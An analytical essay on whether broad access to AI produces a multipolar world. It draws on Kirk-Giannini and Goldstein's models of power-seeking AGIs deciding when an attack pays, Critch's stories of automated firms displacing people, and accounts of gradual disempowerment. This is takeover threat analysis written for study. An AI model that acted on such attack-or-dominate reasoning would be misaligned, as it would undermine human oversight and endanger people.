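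Developers that give away their models to compete will do so only while it helps them, and some are already becoming less generous for commercial reasons. Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2. Alibaba lets anyone use the 27-billion-weight version of its Qwen 3.8-Max freely but restricts commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion weights. RedMonk also finds that developers now take longer to publish weights after announcing a model.

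### What particular policies would do

Chip export controls have an uncertain effect on the number of poles. They could keep a rival state from catching up, which would leave fewer poles, or push it to develop its own chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips and trying to use them in place of Nvidia's. If that works, China would be more independent than it was before the controls.

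Whether public compute leads to a multipolar world depends mainly on its scale. A small pool of chips helps universities and start-ups, whereas a programme with as much compute as the leading developers have could help a state become or remain a pole, as long as no foreign government could cut off its access to chips.

Whether a joint international project leads to a multipolar world depends mostly on who holds the weights and whether members can leave. Suppose twenty countries build one advanced AI together. If the project keeps the only copy and can overrule its members, it may become a singleton, no matter how many citizens use its services. If every country receives the weights and has the chips to run them, the project could create several poles or preserve those that already exist. Bostrom notes that coordination may be easier when only a few actors have advanced AI, so distributing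 the weights widely before an agreement could make such a project harder to set up.

The entries below are judgements about the likely direction of each effect.

| Measure | Likely effect on access | Likely effect on the number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap hosted access | Many more users, for as long as the supplier allows it | Little direct effect; may strengthen the leading supplier |
| Open weights | More users, hosts and developers, if they can get chips | A modest increase if states or large firms can build on them; little if the leader's private models are far ahead |
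| Public compute | More researchers and start-ups can build and run models | None for small schemes; could add or preserve a pole on the scale of the leading developers |
| Chip export controls | Less in the target country, and elsewhere if its developers publish fewer open models | Fewer if the rival falls behind; no lasting change, or a more independent rival, if it makes its own chips |
| Joint international project | Anything from project staff to the whole world, depending on its rules | One if the project can overrule its members; several if they hold the weights and chips and can leave |

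## Whether arguments about one carry over to the other

Broad access leads to a multipolar world only under demanding conditions, so a reason to want or fear one may not apply to the other. Two common arguments rely on such a reason applying to both. Supporters of openness argue that concentrated power is dangerous and that access spreads power, so a multipolar takeoff is desirable. People worried about instability argue that several poles lead to races and war, so governments should restrict public access. Each argument moves between access and multipolarity, which requires a premise linking the two that people rarely state.

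### From concentrated power to a multipolar takeoff

Written out, the supporters' argument is:

1. Concentrated power over AI is dangerous.
2. Access to AI spreads power.
3. So a takeoff with several projects close together is desirable.

The claim about access involves a different kind of power. Concentration is dangerous because it gives a few people power over everyone else, whereas access mainly gives users power to do more for themselves. The conclusion is also about projects going through takeoff, not users, and hardly any users run such a project.

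The argument also has to assume that access gives several actors enough independent control and compute to keep up with the leader, and that several poles are less dangerous than one. The second assumption is by itself a reason to want a multipolar takeoff, even one in which no member of the public can use AI. Broad access would then be one possible way to bring it about, along with treaties or public compute.

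Opinion polls can seem to support the argument without supplying its missing premises. For his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asked people on three platforms to imagine a technology too dangerous for everyone to use. They chose between giving one group a monopoly on it and delaying it for ten years. The group was a company, a government or a multinational body, and the majority preferred the delay in all nine polls.

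According to Buterin, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2023), many people are attracted to the conclusion that lots of companies should develop lots of AIs, so that none becomes far more powerful than the others. But the polls, which the newsletter calls extremely unscientific, didn't offer that option. Someone who would rather wait ten years than accept a monopoly might also rather wait than live with five rival projects.

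### From rivalry to restricting the public

The argument for restricting access is shorter:

1. A world with several poles risks races and war.
2. So governments should restrict public access to AI.

The dangers of a multipolar scenario support restricting public access to AI only if that access creates more poles or makes the existing ones more likely to race or fight. The poles are actors that can resist one another, and most of the public can't resist any of them. If the United States and China both closed their best models to the public, they could keep racing each other. An argument for a restriction also has to show that the restriction would prevent more harm than it caused.

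The missing premise could be true in several ways. Published weights might help a third state get close to the frontier, leaving every developer less time for safety. Subscriptions help fund the race between developers. A private hacker might use a public model to attack a power grid, and the victim might blame a rival government. These dangers call for different restrictions, and none of them is a reason to stop a teacher from planning lessons with a chatbot. Keeping weights secret doesn't reduce subscription income, for example, and better safeguards against hacking don't prevent a third state from catching up.

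Some people who argue this way may really be worried about misuse, which is a good reason to restrict some capabilities but has nothing to do with the number of poles. A chemical weapon made with an AI's help would be just as deadly under a world government. Sienicki and Sienicki treat harmful human use and competitive deployment as separate routes to catastrophe, which may have different causes and need different safeguards. Misuse, for example, can begin with a system that works as its developer intended.

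### Counting users and counting poles

Suppose N people can use a dangerous capability, and each has the same small chance p of causing a disaster with it over some period. If they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each user has a one-in-a-million chance, this comes to about 10% with 100,000 users, 63% with a million and 95% with three million.

The risk of rivalry depends on the number of poles. With n poles, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could come into conflict, which is one pair for two poles, three for three, and ten for five. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of going to war in a given year, the chance of at least one war that year would be 1% with two poles and about 9.6% with five.

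The chance of disastrous misuse depends on the number of users, while the number of relations that could go wrong depends on the number of poles. If a company with no rivals grows from 100,000 users to a million, the chance of disastrous misuse rises from 10% to 63%, but there is still only one pole. If five governments each let 200 officials use a closed model, there are ten pairs of governments whose relations could go wrong, but the 1,000 users together have only about a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster.

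The 63% is only an illustration, since the one-in-a-million chance is invented. The real chance also varies greatly from person to person. If a few thousand people account for nearly all the danger, a supplier that can identify them could remove most of it and keep everyone else as customers. If safeguards made each user ten times less likely to cause a disaster, ten million people could use the model at the same overall risk. The calculation also leaves out users who prevent disasters, such as an engineer who finds a flaw in a water company's software before an attacker does.

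It also assumes that users' chances of causing a disaster are independent. Suppose instead that nobody can cause a disaster unless somebody publishes a working jailbreak, and that there is a 10% chance of this happening. If it does, each of a million users has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster. Each user's overall chance is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63% to about 10%. But if the jailbreak does appear, the expected number of disasters is about ten instead of one.

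The rivalry sum gives equal weight to every relation, although one bitter rivalry can be more dangerous than ten calm relations. If the single relation between two poles had a 10% chance of leading to war, and each of the ten relations between five poles had a 1% chance, the two worlds would be about equally dangerous. Relations also affect one another. A state may not attack one rival because three others would respond, or alliances may draw all five poles into a war between two of them. A single pole has no relations with other poles, but it can still oppress its people or face a revolt.

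### The case for several poles

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several poles are probably safer than one. Their poles are autonomous AGIs that seek power. They suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned, but if a large number survive, about 10% of them will be aligned and can advocate for humanity.

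If each AGI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65% with ten AGIs (1 − 0.9^10) and over 99% with fifty. But some of the fifty would almost certainly be misaligned, and probably a large majority would be. People would therefore need the aligned minority to be strong enough to protect them, or some of the misaligned AGIs to find humans useful as allies.

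Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that several AGIs might fight a long and inconclusive war in which humanity became a "civilian casualty". If that were likely enough, gambling on a single AGI could be safer. Their preference for a multipolar outcome is tentative, and it doesn't carry over directly to states. If five governments controlled obedient AIs, the danger would come from the governments' aims, and an AI's likelihood of developing good values by itself might matter little.

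Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, sees two further advantages in having several poles: agents can form coalitions against one that threatens to dominate, and people can learn from experience with different systems and improve them. He also warns that competition may erode the agents' values and that the agents may fail to coordinate. He thinks that whether the future has one pole or several depends partly on whether cyberattack or cyberdefence has the advantage.

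Supporters of decentralised AI also hope that AI will make coordination easier. Much cooperation fails because people can't find a suitable partner, can't agree on terms or can't trust each other to keep a promise. A personal AI could search for partners and negotiate, and two AIs that could read each other's code might verify that both would keep their side of a bargain. This would be useful in a multipolar world, where nobody can impose an agreement on everyone, but people could use the same tools under a single government, so these benefits are a reason to want good AI agents whatever the number of poles.

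### Attack, defence and uncertainty

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also extend their basic model, in which the first AGI wins if its attack takes less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. In one version, they give each of these times an average and a spread. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, a unipolar outcome is almost certain. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and the same defence time, the probability of a unipolar outcome falls to about 0.3%.

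Research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system has many flaws and each side finds only one, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can get in. If the defender invests enough to find and fix most of the flaws, the advantage may shift to the defender.

In the next version of the model, an AGI attacks only if it expects to gain from it. Suppose, using invented values, that it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 50. It will attack if its chance of success is above 20%, because 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60. If its rivals could punish it so severely that it valued failure at −300, it would need a chance above 90%. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the first AGI will almost always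 attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

Letting either AGI attack or defend makes little difference, because the lagging one is unlikely to attack. To succeed, it would have to make up its lag and finish its attack before the leader's defence was ready. With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 10 days, its attack would come 80 days too late. With the same times, an attack by the leader would succeed easily.

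An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is therefore much more cautious. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of being the leader, it can expect an attack to have only about a 50% chance of success in this example, and it has more reason to fear being attacked. More rivals make it more cautious still, because it has to defeat all of them to become the only pole. An attacker with an independent 92% chance of defeating each rival would have about a 66% chance of defeating five. So although more poles mean more relationships that could go wrong, they may also make each pole less willing to attack.

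Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker, improving defences, limiting the resources of all AGI projects and increasing each AGI's uncertainty about its rivals' strength. None of these requires public access to AI, and keeping rivals uncertain may even require secrecy, because a developer that publishes the weights of its best model shows rivals how strong that model is. Someone who wants a multipolar outcome for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's reasons could therefore oppose open weights without contradiction.

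Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are less sure about increasing the number of AGI projects. More projects would shorten the lag between them, but would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AGIs and to detect and disable any that somebody built. Overall, increasing the number might not make people safer.

Their results also depend on AGIs failing to avoid war by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the leading AGI could accept a concession and still gain by attacking later, so the weaker AGI has no reason to make one. If trade were valuable enough for the leader to keep its promises, a multipolar outcome would be more likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't recommend using the model for a conflict between AGIs and humanity, which they expect to look more like a conventional war.

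### How competition could push people aside

A balance between poles could last and still be disastrous for people. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes several ways this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his main story, competing technology companies sell software that can manage other businesses. Businesses that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all businesses adopt it and automate more and more decisions. The most automated businesses begin trading mainly with one another, in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing, until they no longer need human workers or customers. Critch calls this network the "production web".

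People benefit for a long time because goods are plentiful and cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts see no harm to consumers. By the time people realise the companies aren't working for humanity's long-term good, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

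Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. Both versions end the same way as the original. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, who still get there if one person wanders off and another takes the lead. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little, because competition would push another company into the same role. He recommends work on individual AIs as well as ways to reduce competitive pressure and help companies cooperate.

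In one fast version, three automated organisations that are covering the Earth with factories divide the planet among themselves to avoid a war. This outcome is multipolar and peaceful, but the agreement leaves no room for people. Critch thinks such factories are more likely under competition than under a single power, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

It isn't obvious why this would happen if each company's AI did what its owners wanted. Owners need food and air, so they would presumably tell their AIs to protect both, and keeping people alive would take only a small part of a very rich economy's output. One possible explanation is that directors would gradually give up control to keep up with their competitors. A board that meets its AI manager every week might find that a competitor without such meetings makes deals faster, and cancel its own. Every board might wish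 that all the others would slow down, but the first to do so would fall behind.

This answer is plausible for the early stages of the story but less so for the end, when directors would have to keep accepting losses of control while their own survival was in danger. It also assumes that no government or agreement between companies could slow everyone down. Critch's story is more convincing as an example of how several poles could fail to protect people than as a prediction that they would.

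Buterin also doubts that people would keep control in a competitive world. In *My techno-optimism*, he argues that a human giving orders to a superintelligent machine would be less intelligent and less well informed than the machine, so civilisations that let people "take a back seat" would outperform those that insisted on human control. If he is right, competition between poles could weaken human control even while it prevented any one pole from dominating.

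Restricting public access wouldn't prevent all of these dangers either. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons and threaten to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't help if the system gives them false information and they have orders to retaliate. All of this could happen even if no member of the public had used either system.

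### Losing influence without a dictator

People might also lose influence without any war or takeover, which Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes their account in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and takes over business decisions. In culture, AI-generated content changes which ideas spread and may exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, an AI-run bureaucracy governs effectively but without democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and eventually people can't reverse the change.

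Everyone could have an excellent AI throughout this process. In a country where every household has a free AI adviser, automated companies might pay 90% of taxes and machines might do nearly all the work. A general strike would once have forced the government to negotiate, but now it would hardly disrupt anything. Each person could do more than before, but citizens as a group would have lost one of their strongest means of pressuring the government. The same could happen in ten rival countries at once, without any of them dominating the others.

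*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that it always depends on who is in control and at what level. A citizen might therefore gain control over her health and finances while citizens together lose control over the economy. People can also lose control without an AI gaining it, because AI disrupts something they depend on. This could happen with systems far less capable than superintelligence, so an analysis that counts poles or looks for a would-be dictator could miss it.

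Chin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems could exercise power over them (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Broad access could directly reduce incapacitation by helping people who would otherwise fall behind, but it would do little about disenfranchisement if AI systems still made the most important decisions.

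Jedlička doubts that society would drift into this situation without a struggle. He objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that could correct them. People interpret what happens to them, form movements and demand new policies, and he expects serious conflict well before the process ends. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to go through.

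This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable. But resistance depends on people being able to strike, vote, organise or refuse to use a system, and gradual disempowerment would take away those kinds of influence. Broad access to AI could help people notice the problem and organise while they still have that influence. If they waited until employers and governments no longer needed them, access to better AI might make little difference.

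### Which access guards against a coup

In a coup, a small group takes over an existing state. Buterin fears that AI will make this easier because rulers will need fewer people to cooperate with them. When he wrote in 2023, OpenAI was serving more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he worries that similar tools could let 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country. He credits soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open, and warns that robot armies would remove this check.

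Suppose a president commands a robot army that runs on one company's model, and 50 million citizens use the same company's chatbot. He orders the robots to close parliament. The chatbot can explain the constitution and help people plan a protest, but it gives them no way to make the robots disobey, and the president could order the company to switch it off. People with open-weight models on their own computers could still use them to help document events and communicate, although the government might use AI surveillance to identify the protesters afterwards.

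Giving access to a few hundred people in the right institutions would probably do more. Experts working for parliament could inspect the army's model for hidden loyalties before the army used it. The robots could require a court's approval before acting inside the country. Parliament, the courts and election officials could also have models as capable as the president's, running on computers he couldn't switch off, to help them detect a plot and protect their networks. The public wouldn't need access to military AI for any of this, and giving it to them would increase the danger of misuse.

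These checks would prevent any one person from taking command of the country, but they don't add a pole, because the country would still act as a single state towards other countries. A multipolar world also doesn't protect citizens from their own rulers, since each of five rival states could have a coup. Rivalry might even make coups easier, if governments removed people from military decisions to respond faster than their enemies.

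### When many users share a few models

Having many users or poles can give a false impression of safety if they all rely on the same models. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions sharing models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions may fail together instead of one at a time.

Suppose ten hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and on any given day each hospital's AI has a 1% chance of making serious errors. If the AIs fail independently, there is about a 9.6% chance that at least one fails that day, but almost no chance that all ten do. If every hospital uses the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the chance of any failure falls to 1%, but every failure affects all ten hospitals and leaves no unaffected hospital to take the patients.

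These failures can also be hard to spot. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that one unusual input can cause all the agents built on the same model to fail together, which may look like agreement. If a hospital checks prescriptions with two independent AIs that each miss 1% of the dangerous ones, both will miss about one in 10,000. If the AIs are copies of the same model and always miss the same prescriptions, the second check adds nothing, but staff still see two approvals.

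Shared models also weaken the case for several poles. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment works if each AGI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned. If fifty AGIs come from the same training and share its flaws, they are all aligned or all misaligned, and humanity's chance of having an ally among them is 10%, the same as with a single AGI.

More variety would help, but it has a drawback. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that varied AGIs would have more to gain from trade and would be harder for a single attacker to disable, but that it might also be harder to align them all by the same method. Hospitals could manage this trade-off more easily by using the best model for most of their work and having a separately trained model from a different developer check its most dangerous decisions.
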